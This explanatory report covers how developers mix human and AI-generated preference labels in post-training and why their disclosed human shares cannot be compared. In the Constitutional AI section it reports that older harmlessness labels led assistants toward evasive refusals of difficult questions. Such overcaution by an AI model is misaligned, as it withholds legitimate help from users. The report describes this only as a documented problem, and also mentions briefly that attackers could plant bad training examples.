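# Human and AI-generated preference labels in post-training, 2024–2026: what developers report and whether the shares can be compared

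## What is a preference label, and who or what can supply one?

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another, or a score that can be used to rank answers. Developers of chat models use these labels in post-training. This stage comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer then uses preference tuning to make the model produce more answers like those judges preferred and fewer like those they rejected.

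People originally made the preference judgments, but language models and automatic checks now make many of them. Technical reports sometimes give a human share, which is the fraction of a stated total that people produced. This share means little unless the reader knows what the total counts, such as prompts, answers or judgments, and that depends on how a label is produced.

Comparisons suit requests that have no single right answer, such as a request for a poem or advice. They also suit the judges, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models, according to the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). But a preference label only ranks answers relative to each other, so the chosen answer can be wrong if the other one was worse.

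### From one prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chat model to explain to a child why the sky is blue. The developer samples two answers. Answer A explains in four short sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Answer B gives the same explanation in the vocabulary of an optics lecture. A judge reads both and picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as a preference pair.

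Judges often record more than which answer they prefer. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. Most developers reduce such marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes an exception. The team recorded four grades of preference and trained its reward models to put the two answers' scores further apart when annotators had called the difference large. Annotators may also see more than two answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Four answers contain six pairs and nine contain thirty-six, so the same dataset looks many times larger when counted in pairs than in prompts.

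There are two common ways to use the pair. The older one is to train a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The link between those numbers and the judge's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

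If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 73 per cent that a judge prefers A. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores does not change it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the judge's actual choice. Here the judge picked A, so the loss is about 0.31 and training adjusts the scores slightly. If the judge had picked B, the loss would have been about 1.31 and the adjustment much larger.

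In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the chat model close to its starting point. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, though people are less directly involved than the name suggests. In the InstructGPT work, the 31,000 prompts for this last stage had no human labels, so human judgment reached the chat model at this stage only through the reward model.

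The second way drops the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, the developer trains the chat model on the stored pairs themselves. The method puts a different score into the Bradley-Terry formula:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the model now / probability under the frozen starting model)

For the blue-sky pair, training widens the gap between A's score and B's. The constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Lambert points out that, oddly, the probability of both answers can fall during training, as long as the rejected one falls further. Nobody quite knows how this affects answers outside the dataset.

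### Where people and models can act

A labeled preference pair requires a prompt, two answers, some criteria for "better" and a judgment. A person or a model can supply each of these, regardless of who supplied the others. A person may also check an existing label, whoever supplied it, and confirm, correct or reject it (human verification, whose procedures are described later).

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant using preference labels that a model supplied by applying principles the researchers had written. The prompts included 42,496 in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers and 140,335 similar ones generated by a model. A model wrote two answers to each prompt. A second model then received the conversation, the two answers, and one of the sixteen principles, drawn at random. One principle was to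 choose the answer that was less harmful and more like what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers stored the probabilities that this second model gave to options (A) and (B) as the label.

For 140,335 of the 182,831 harmlessness pairs, models wrote the prompt and the answers and made the judgment. People supplied the criteria and gave the judging model a few worked examples. It is fair to describe such a pair both as "synthetic" and as governed by human principles.

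The same project also used 135,296 helpfulness comparisons judged by crowdworkers, and trained a single reward model on the mixture. Across the mixture, people made about 43 per cent of the judgments, wrote about 56 per cent of the prompts and wrote none of the answers. A developer could accurately report any of these three figures as the human share.

Humans can also judge text written mostly by models. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's work on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Many of the prompts came from real users, models wrote the answers, and paid annotators ranked the answers by how engaging they were. In a separate task, annotators tried to push a character out of its role, and when both answers broke the character's instructions, they wrote a replacement.

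### Who or what makes the judgment

Most of the argument over human and synthetic labels is about the judgment of which answer is better. A paid annotator compares answers under written instructions, usually through a data vendor. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, and the contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. An expert does the same job with knowledge that most annotators lack, for example in mathematics or programming.

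A user vote comes from someone using the product who has no instructions to follow. It may be a choice between two answers shown side by side, a thumbs up, or the next thing the person does. Nie and colleagues experimented with five such signals and kept two, a thumbs up and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. They used these two only to select training examples. The signals stayed noisy after heavy filtering, and the annotators' rankings remained the main source of reward.

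An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. One widely copied prompt contains instructions to act as an impartial evaluator, give an explanation first, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with A, B or a tie. A reward model can also serve as a judge when a developer uses it to score two new answers and labels the higher-scoring one as chosen. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving scores are usually called generative reward models. A synthetic label is any label that a model produces in place of a person. Developers have often used human judgments to train or guide that model, and those earlier judgments are the synthetic label's upstream human labels.

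A program can supply a label without relying on an opinion, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a unit test on code. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that goes with the textbook, Lambert gives an example in which a developer asks a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase, then asks again without the lowercase rule. The developer stores the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. A few lines of code can confirm the difference, so no person or AI model has to judge the answers. When the result of such a check is used directly as the score in reinforcement learning, it is called a verifiable reward.

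InstructGPT, in early 2022, used only human comparisons to train its reward model. In December of that year, Constitutional AI kept human judgments for helpfulness, replaced them with model judgments for harmlessness, and named the latter practice reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers have since combined human and model judgments, but they seldom publish the proportions. The terms RLHF and RLAIF refer to who judged the training pairs. In both, a model usually assigns the reward during the reinforcement learning itself, as Bai and colleagues note about ordinary RLHF.

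### Why human labels are expensive

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent.

Some of the money pays for organisation. Buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions full of corner cases. Buyers must book work in mathematics or code weeks ahead because vendors have few people who can do it. The labels then arrive in weekly batches. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers over about six weeks. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a good part of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. At one to ten dollars a label, that contract would yield between 50,000 and 500,000 labels if all the money went on labels.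 An LLM judge could produce 500,000 for under $5,000.

A team that buys human preference labels without a working training pipeline cannot tell the vendor what to fix, and may spend the last weeks buying comparisons between answers written by a model it no longer trusts. Lambert, who commissioned human data while on a team at Hugging Face, thinks millions of dollars' worth of these labels are probably never used to train a final model.

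Quality control adds to the cost of preference labels, but it cannot cleanly separate carelessness from honest disagreement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that preferences, unlike labels on photographs of cats, typically have no true answer to check against, because two careful people may legitimately differ. The finished model's performance is no better as a test, since it comes late and reflects everyone's work at once. Buyers still have to pay for monitoring because, the paper argues, annotators will otherwise drift towards quick, random choices.

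### Why they go stale

A preference label compares two particular answers, and the model that wrote them soon changes, which makes the label less useful for training. Developers therefore want "on-policy" labels, which here means labels on answers from the current family of models.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why a reward model can become less accurate during reinforcement learning. The reward model cannot match human judgment on every answer, so training fits it to answers like the labelled ones. Reinforcement learning then moves the chat model towards other answers, which a different reward model would fit better. The original reward model still scores these answers, and its errors affect what the chat model learns. Even an unlimited supply of labels on the original kind of answer may not produce the best chat model.

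Developers can keep a reward model accurate by collecting new preference labels as the chat model changes. For *Llama 2*, Meta gathered more than 1.4 million human comparisons in successive batches, using the latest version of the chat model each time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new annotations, and harder prompts as the model improved. Labels are also less informative when the two responses are close in quality. On the *Llama 2* helpfulness test set, the reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 per cent of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7 per cent of those they had marked as negligibly different or unsure, which is little better than chance.

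Old labels keep some value. The *Llama 3* team trained each reward model on all the preference data it had collected so far, and used the newest batches for direct preference tuning. For *Llama 2*, Meta mixed in public datasets built on other models' answers and saw no harm. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that pairs of a small model's own answers did not always help it, and that answers from a different model could work better. The model was Zephyr-7B. The paper attributes this to the quality and variety of the answers, which sometimes matter more than their source. These findings weaken the rule that labels should compare the current model's own answers, but the reason for it still holds, at least for reward models that have to score a model whose answers change during training.

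Labels can also become outdated when a developer changes its mind about what makes a good answer. Anthropic had once asked crowdworkers simply to pick the more harmless answer, and they often chose evasive refusals. The researchers later decided that an assistant should engage with difficult questions and explain any objection, but their existing human labels still favoured evasion. Bai and colleagues suspected that reward models trained on those labels also rewarded evasion. Changing the labels would have meant paying people to judge again. When a model is the judge, a developer can rewrite the principle the model applies and rerun the labelling. Bai and colleagues gave the time saved as one reason for trying this.

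## What do the reports say about who made their labels?

Developers describe a model's training in technical reports, which explain methods at length, and in model cards, which are shorter and have fixed headings such as training data and known limits. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of the content used for training. To calculate the human share of the preference labels, a reader would need one of these documents to state how many labels the developer used and how many of them came from people.

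Apple, Google and NVIDIA all mention human judgment in their publications from 2024 to 2026, but none of the statements discussed below includes the numbers of both human and AI-generated labels. The best-known percentage comes from NVIDIA, which reported in 2024 that over 98 per cent of the alignment data for its Nemotron-4 340B model was synthetic. More often, developers name a source of judgments without giving an amount.

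### Human judgment without an amount

Apple gave its fullest account in 2024 in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, its first report on the models behind the AI features of its phones and computers. Annotators saw two model-written answers to the same prompt, picked the better one and marked how much better it was, from "significantly" down to "negligibly". They also graded each answer separately for following instructions, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Apple trained the reward model on both the comparisons and the grades. It took the answers for each new batch of comparisons from a "model committee" of its most promising recent models, and updated the reward model after each batch.

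Apple describes its 2024 post-training data as "both human annotated and synthetic data". The synthetic data it describes consists of mathematics, tool use and programming exercises, largely solutions for the model to imitate, so the phrase doesn't show that Apple mixed human and model preference labels. Apple uses an LLM judge to check mathematical solutions when it has no known answer to compare them with. As far as the description goes, people made the comparisons that trained the reward model. Apple's account of how it collected these comparisons doesn't include how many there were.

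Apple's 2025 report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, gives less detail about the annotators. Apple says it collected a "large volume" of preference data, now with images as well as text, but does not say who judged it. People must have judged at least some of it, because Apple took random samples and measured how often "human graders" agreed. The graders differed on about 20 to 30 per cent of the data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT disagreed on about 27 per cent of comparisons, so Apple's rate is not unusual.

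Apple's human judgments influenced which prompts the model practised on in reinforcement learning, as well as the scores it received. This second use would not appear in a simple count of labels. Apple trained a separate reward model to predict where preference labels would agree with the grades given to each answer. It then used the predictions to select the prompts with the most consistent signals from each group of similar prompts. The new set raised overall satisfaction in human tests by 1.3 to 2.0 per cent, depending on the region.

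During reinforcement learning, according to the 2025 report, the reward model scored answers to general text prompts and to prompts with images, while rule-based checks scored answers to mathematics prompts and to science questions with images. The report mentions an LLM judge only in a list of signals that Apple's training system can accept. A reader who searched for "LLM-as-a-judge" could therefore count Apple among the users of AI feedback, although the published recipe does not include an LLM judge.

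Google's statements are shorter. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models that anyone can download, lists three sources of reward: reward models "trained with human feedback data", feedback from running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists "human-preference data" among the ingredients of post-training. The later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to that card.

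Google (2026) used almost the same sentence in its July 2026 public summary of training content for the Gemini 3 Pro family, which says the post-training data included "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". The company's summary for Gemma 4, a much smaller downloadable model, repeats this word for word. The sentence is evidently standard text, and readers can learn little from it about how Google trained either model. It may also be out of date for the flagship Gemini line, since Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists a card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026.

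Google said more about Gemini 2.5 in its answers to a long transparency questionnaire from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* prints each answer with a score. Google lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. A critic here is a model that grades answers, so the phrase covers both human and model judgments but doesn't show how much each contributed.

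In another answer to the questionnaire, Google describes how it made training data for this safety work. Models interacted with one another to produce prompts for improving the reward model. Google then used "custom data generation recipes" to obtain a representative sample of responses. It says these recipes were "loosely inspired by" Anthropic's Constitutional AI and that people also revised responses. Models thus supplied at least some of the prompts and responses. The human share of preference labels depends on who compared the responses, which Google does not report.

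### Categories in place of amounts

Some model cards have a box for the labelling method. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model for AI agents released in August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) entered "Hybrid: Automated, Manually-Labeled, Synthetic", meaning that programs, people and models all labelled something. The entry covers more than 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, nearly all of it pretraining text, which needs no preference labels. A developer could make the same entry whether it paid people to label 1% of its datasets or 99%.

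The Nemotron card also lists a dataset called "Synthetic Human Preference". Its size is undisclosed, but the card names eleven models that helped to generate it, including versions of Qwen, Mistral, Kimi and DeepSeek. The title could mean, among other things, that these models wrote answers for people to compare or that they made the comparisons in place of people. If a "human preference" dataset can be synthetic, then Google's phrase "human-preference data" doesn't guarantee that the judges were human either, though that is its natural meaning.

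A category can also be less informative than what the developer has published elsewhere. NVIDIA hosts a card for Google's Gemma 4 31B on its site, where the entry for training labels is "Undisclosed" and the entry for evaluation labels is "Hybrid: Automated, Human". But Google's own summary for Gemma 4 mentions human-preference data. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same model differently if they read different documents.

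### Numbers that count something else

Several of these documents give percentages or large counts near a passage about human data, and these figures are easy to misread as describing that data. For example, Apple's 2025 report gives an 80:20 split between English and other languages in a paragraph about SFT and reinforcement learning. In the next sentence, it describes the datasets for both stages as a combination of human-written and synthetic material.

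The 2024 report gives a larger figure, more than a million, for the answers Apple used to train its on-device model. Apple's models wrote these answers, and its reward model picked the best one for each prompt. Human preferences affected the choice only through the reward model, so the figure measures how widely Apple applied its annotators' judgments, not how many judgments they made.

NVIDIA comes closest to reporting how many choices a model made. Two of the chat datasets on the Nemotron 3.5 Lightning card contain 646,738 and 644,286 entries, or about 1.29 million together. The model GLM-5 generated the conversations, and a generative reward model picked the best of four candidates. The number of judgments is uncertain because the card does not specify whether the reward model picked once per conversation or once per turn. The card also does not give the number of choices made by people.

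People wrote the prompts for these conversations, and a reward model chose between the answers GLM-5 wrote. NVIDIA took the prompts from datasets published by Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. It lists only the datasets' "user prompts" as its starting material, although a name such as "arena-human-preference-140k" could suggest that it used the human votes too. Those votes were on other models' answers, so they could not rank GLM-5's.

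A report may also include human judgments only as test results. In June 2026, Apple published an overview of its third generation of models. In its quality comparisons, graders preferred the new small model on 45.6 per cent of text prompts and its predecessor on 23.3 per cent. Apple says that it combined supervised fine-tuning with "multi-stage reinforcement learning" in training, but does not say who or what supplied the reward. It promised a technical report for later that summer. The overview is a short web page, so the omission is poor evidence that Apple has become more secretive since 2024 or stopped buying human labels.

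The same doubt applies to users' votes, which a developer may use to train the next model or, as Lambert notes, only to compare versions. Apple rules out this source. It states in all three of its published accounts that it does not train on users' personal data, and in the two later ones that it does not train on their interactions either.

### Training without new human labels

A report may give no human share of preference labels because the developer used none. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, describes reinforcement learning that relied entirely on verifiable rewards. Every prompt in this stage allowed an "unambiguous, programmatic correctness check". The developers therefore trained no reward model, which avoided the risk that such a model's errors would dominate the training signal. They ran the stage once for a model that answers directly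 and once for a model that reasons at length first.

Those two runs used no preference labels, so the human share is undefined. Recording it as "0 per cent human" in a survey would group JetBrains with developers who replaced annotators with an LLM judge, which is a different decision with different risks. Unit tests avoid errors of taste, but they cover only what whoever wrote them thought to test.

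*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open post-training recipe, uses an existing public reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series instead of "an in-house or newly human-labeled model". Its developers considered three public preference datasets, including Anthropic's early comparisons and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, but only as sources of prompts. The run they released used the Anthropic prompts. The reward model scored the chat model's new answers, so the developers did not need the choices that Anthropic's crowdworkers had recorded years earlier. They preferred this method to direct preference optimisation because it applied the reward to the model's own current answers.

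The developers left out prompts about following complex instructions and about agentic tasks because the existing reward model they used, Skywork-Reward-V2, was not reliable at checking whether an answer met all the constraints. They report buying no new human labels for this stage. But people helped label the data behind Skywork-Reward-V2, so whether the human share is zero depends on whether a survey counts those earlier labels.

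### The claims side by side

The table sorts these statements by how much they disclose about the judges. It gives the numbers readers are most likely to notice and what each one counts.

| Document and date | Disclosure | Words used about judgments | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning card, August 2026 | Some counts, no share | "Hybrid: Automated, Manually-Labeled, Synthetic" | 646,738 and 644,286 | Entries in two chat datasets with answers picked by a reward model |
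| *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, 2024 | Source, no amount | Annotators "compare and rank two model responses" | Over 1 million | Model-written answers used to train the on-device model |
| *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, July 2025 | Source, no amount | "Large volume" of preference data; "human graders" for samples | 20–30% | Preference data on which graders differed |
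| *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, March 2025 | Source, no amount | Reward models "trained with human feedback data" | None | – |
| Google's answers on Gemini 2.5 to Stanford CRFM | Sources, no amounts | "Human and critic feedback" | None | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro card, November 2025 | Source, no amount | "Human-preference data" | None | – |
| Google, summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, July 2026 | Source, no amount | "Human-preference data" | None | – |
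| Google, summary for Gemma 4, 2026 | Source, no amount | "Human-preference data" | None | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Nothing of its own | Refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card | None | – |
| NVIDIA, hosted card for Gemma 4 31B | Nothing | "Undisclosed" | None | – |
| Apple, overview of third-generation models, June 2026 | Nothing | "Multi-stage reinforcement learning" | 45.6% and 23.3% | Test prompts on which graders preferred the new or the old small model |
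| *Mellum2 Technical Report*, May 2026 | No preference labels in reinforcement learning | Automatic checks, no reward model | None | – |
| *Rufus-Air*, September 2026 | No new human labels in reinforcement learning | "An open reward model" | None | – |

None of the thirteen statements gives a human share of preference labels, or a total from which a reader could calculate one. Meta's 2023 count of human comparisons for Llama 2 was more informative than anything in the table. The table leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Amazon, Cohere and the large Chinese developers, so it cannot show how often developers across the industry state a share. It also leaves out Llama 3 and the open pipelines of Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and Phi-4, whose developers explain more about how they obtained their labels.

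### Is the balance unknown?

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the post-training textbook, that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is "unknown". The table supports this for Apple and Google. The phrase "human and critic feedback" would be accurate whether people had made 95 per cent of the judgments or 5 per cent.

The judgment is too sweeping for some smaller projects. The Mellum 2 developers state that their reinforcement learning needed no reward model, and the Rufus-Air developers name the reward model they borrowed. Lambert explains that many teams new to this kind of training skip human preference data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. That probably explains the openness, since these teams can publish the whole recipe without giving away anything they paid annotators for.

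The clearest public accounts may therefore come from the projects that bought the fewest human labels. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human datasets released for models. An average of the pipelines that outsiders can inspect would probably underestimate how much human judgment the large companies still buy, but nobody can say by how much without those companies' figures.

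Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by estimating what developers spend. In a 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert compared the reports on Llama 3.1, Nemotron-4 340B and Apple's first models. He concluded that models now wrote the example answers, and that preference data was the only human part left in the standard recipe. The essay quotes Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, as willing to spend "100%" of the alignment data budget on preferences. But it also notes that NVIDIA had used a large amount of synthetic data in place of human preferences for Nemotron, so one of the three reports was already an exception.

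Lambert estimated from the Llama 2 figures and rumours that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. At $1–10 a label, $10–20 million would buy between one million and twenty million labels. That range is too wide to be of much use, and even a precise figure would leave out the labels that models made. Vendors' customer lists are no better as evidence, because Lambert reports that some data companies have named customers they had never worked with.

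### Why developers may leave the figure out

When Stanford CRFM asked Google for its main sources of new human-generated data, the company declined to disclose them, citing safety and security. It argued that detailed reporting "provides a roadmap for attackers" who want to reconstruct or manipulate the training data. Google also declined to say how much data it had used, replying only, "We do not disclose this."

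The security argument has some force as a reason to withhold the names of vendors and public datasets, because attackers who knew which ones a developer relied on would have a better idea of where to plant bad examples. Knowing only the percentage of labels made by humans would not help them do that. Google may have other objections to publishing that percentage, but it was not asked for it and gives no such objections in these answers.

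Lambert notes that data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to release the data they buy, which helps explain why so few human preference labels are public. A developer could usually still report how many labels it bought, unless its contract also made the number confidential. Some contracts plausibly do, but this is conjecture.

Commercial rivalry is the most obvious motive for withholding these figures, but it too is conjecture. In the 2024 essay, Lambert called the human datasets "costly and guarded". Competitors could use a label count to roughly estimate a developer's budget, and the human share to judge how far it trusted models to replace annotators. A developer that had found a cheaper substitute for annotators would also have good reason not to tell rivals who were still paying for human labels.

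Reputation could also affect what developers report. A very low human share might make the term "human feedback" seem exaggerated, while a large number of human labels leads people to ask about the workers who made them. Stanford CRFM asks developers about their data workers, including how much they earn and where they live. Google described a policy of paying above the local living wage, but gave neither pay rates nor countries, and scored no point.

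Developers might also keep quiet about using a competitor's model as a judge because disclosing it could be embarrassing. According to Lambert, companies had by 2024 added terms that forbid customers to train on their models' outputs. But NVIDIA seems unworried about naming other companies' models. Its Nemotron card lists GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 among the models used to make its data.

NVIDIA may have left out the share because nobody asked for it, though this is a guess. The card has a box for the labelling method but none for the proportion of labels made by each method. Secrecy is a poorer explanation, because the company names more than a hundred datasets on the card, often with the generating model and sometimes with the number of entries. It also released its final training data alongside the model, although much of it requires approval to download.

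Stanford CRFM does not ask developers what share of their preference labels people made, either. Its first twenty questions concern data, and Google earned five of the twenty points, two of them for describing its synthetic data. A developer could earn all twenty without revealing that share. In one example from the questionnaire's guidance, a developer whose annotators compare model-written answers should report both human annotation and model-generated data. That is correct, but readers still can't tell how many of the labels came from people.

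## How do people edit or check what models have ranked?

Developers use "human annotation" for at least four different tasks. If nobody has judged the two explanations of why the sky is blue, an annotator reads both and picks the better one, which is ranking from scratch. If the answers are already ranked, perhaps in an older dataset, the annotator may reorder them. If a model has labelled answer A as better, the annotator may only have to confirm or reject that label. The annotator may also rewrite the better answer, which adds a third answer meant to be better than both.

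A developer could truthfully call the result of any of these tasks "human-annotated", even though a person who ranks from scratch makes the whole judgment and a person who confirms a label may do little more than accept it without objecting. When there are only two answers, rejecting a label is the same as reordering them, but rejecting a ranking of three or more leaves the developer without a ranking.

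### Ranking from scratch or checking a label

NVIDIA's dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an example of people ranking answers from scratch. Each pair contained answers from two of 17 models, and three to five annotators judged it independently. NVIDIA removed any pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid answer, and kept the three judgments that agreed most for each remaining pair. One pair in the finished dataset can therefore represent five human judgments, and the three that were kept make the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

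Checking a model's label is quicker than labelling without it. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small test of this, with labels for the emotions in short texts instead of preferences. Two annotators first reviewed a model's labels for 40 texts, then worked without seeing the model's answers. Working blind took about 50 per cent longer, and agreement, which had been 70 to 80 per cent, fell only slightly. The researchers chose the quicker method for another 160 texts. Seeing the model's labels may have helped the annotators notice emotions they would have missed, or simply swayed them towards the model's answers. Either would raise agreement, so the agreement rate doesn't show whether the checked labels were as good as the blind ones.

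Some developers ask people to judge only a sample. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, annotators compared the answers to 300 prompts and chose A, B or a tie. The developers used these rankings, which people made from scratch, only to test labels that models had already produced. People agreed with each other nearly 80 per cent of the time. People and models agreed around 80 per cent of the time or more, with a high of 90.33 per cent, and models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. The developers took this as evidence that the synthetic labels were reliable. Models could also agree so often because they share biases, which 300 comparisons are unlikely to reveal.

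A common compromise is to send people only the doubtful cases. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes several earlier projects in which a model labels everything, a verifier scores how likely each label is to be correct, and people redo a subset chosen by those scores. This saves a lot of human time, but people may never see a wrong label that the verifier scored as likely to be correct.

### Rewriting the better answer

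Meta's annotators for Llama 3 ranked answers from scratch. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, they saw two answers from different models, picked one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then encouraged them to improve that answer, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model how to revise it, so an "edited" answer might contain no words written by a person.

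Meta ranked the three answers as edited > chosen > rejected. This gives three preference pairs, but the annotator had compared only the original two answers. The other two pairs are valid only if the edit was an improvement. That is usually a safe assumption, since the annotator had just been asked to improve the text, but it means the number of pairs is a poor measure of the number of judgments.

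*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks down its human preference data by subject. General English accounts for 81.99 per cent of the comparisons, coding for 6.93 per cent, reasoning and tools for 5.89 per cent, and other languages for 5.19 per cent. Meta doesn't give the total number of comparisons and says only that "a portion" of the data includes an edited answer, so readers can't tell from these figures how often people edited answers.

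Even a total count of Meta's preference labels would have needed explanation. Annotators held conversations with the models, averaging 3.8 turns, and compared answers at each turn. Meta then split each conversation into separate examples, so a count of examples would be several times larger than a count of conversations. It trained only on pairs where the annotator had called one answer "significantly better" or "better", so it must have paid for more labels than it used.

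The report gives one percentage for human work elsewhere. Human annotations make up 2.4 per cent of Llama 3's multilingual SFT data, but these are mostly open-ended prompts from linguists and native speakers, so the figure does not show who judged the answers.

Rewritten answers can also be used for purposes other than ranking. NVIDIA collected human feedback and edits for *HelpSteer3* (2025) to train two specialised models. One criticises another model's draft answer to a user's question, and the other, trained on the human edits, revises the draft. A survey that counted only preference labels would not include this work.

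### How Skywork AI sorted 40 million pairs

Lambert's 2024 essay in Interconnects left open how much LLM judges and reward models could replace human work on preferences. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one attempt at this in unusual detail. They built the reward models at Skywork AI, and the Rufus-Air developers later used one of them.

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Every pair already had a chosen and a rejected answer, and over 99 per cent included text written by models. The team had to work out which of the existing labels to trust, and it kept 26 million pairs.

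Language models wrote notes on each pair before anyone judged it. The notes covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a good answer should have, and how to judge that pair. People checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the type of task in 96.2 per cent of cases and with the objectivity rating in 87.4 per cent.

The first stage began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork collection. Annotators verified some of them, and Liu and colleagues call the results "gold" labels. LLM judges verified others, which produced "silver" labels. The team then repeated these steps for eight rounds:

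1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. Find gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified public data.
3. For each retrieved pair, find similar gold pairs and show them, with their human labels, to several LLM judges. Each judge answers more than once, and the combined answers become a silver label.
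4. Add the annotators' new labels to the gold set and the judges' labels to the silver set.

The number of similar pairs retrieved in step 2, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the choice people made:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The team retrieves up to eight new pairs when the reward model disagrees with the human label, up to four when it agrees with a probability of 0.6, and only one when the probability is 0.95. New labels therefore go mostly to the kinds of questions on which the reward model and annotators disagree.

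The first stage produced roughly a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions, with no labelling by hand. A pair could stay if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, LLM judges decided, again using human-labelled examples.

The team also trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone and used it as another filter. A pair passed if its existing label matched the choices of this gold model and of either the LLM judges or the best reward model. About five million pairs passed this way without new labelling.

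Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pool of 14 million discarded pairs and added swapped pairs to the training data. Their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the public labels were the wrong way round, although the team lacked the resources to check the swapped pairs thoroughly.

### How many of the pairs did people label?

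The description of the first stage gives only a combined total of roughly a million gold and silver pairs, so the human share of the 26 million pairs kept is at most about 4 per cent. According to an appendix, fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, which lowers that limit to less than 2 per cent.

The true figure may be even lower. In another appendix, Liu and colleagues write that fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. That is about 78,000 to 117,000 labels, or 0.3 to 0.45 per cent of the pairs kept. They also suggest to other developers that around 100,000 carefully chosen gold pairs are enough, which is consistent with this estimate.

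Each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so the whole effort might have cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The difference is partly because some of the paper's authors worked on the labels without extra pay.

The paper also reports an experiment with an earlier mixture of 16 million pairs. Training on 1.8 per cent of them, about 290,000, was enough for a small reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which was almost nine times its size. The 1.8 per cent is the share of the whole mixture used for training, regardless of who or what labelled the pairs, though it is easy to mistake for the human share.

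A share below 2 per cent also understates how much the human labels mattered. In the first stage, the reward model learned from silver labels, while the developers used the gold labels to choose its best version, find its mistakes and provide examples for the LLM judges. They later trained the gold model on these human labels and used it to help filter millions of pairs that no annotator had seen. One human label could therefore affect many synthetic ones, which a count of training pairs would not show.

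Liu and colleagues tested the filtering by asking people to judge samples from the second stage. When the gold model, which learned only from human-verified labels, filtered alone, people agreed with 84 per cent of the labels it kept and 88 per cent of those it reversed. For the best reward model from the first stage, which learned from silver labels, the figures were 78 and 79 per cent. Agreement was highest when both models were used together, at 86 and 92 per cent.

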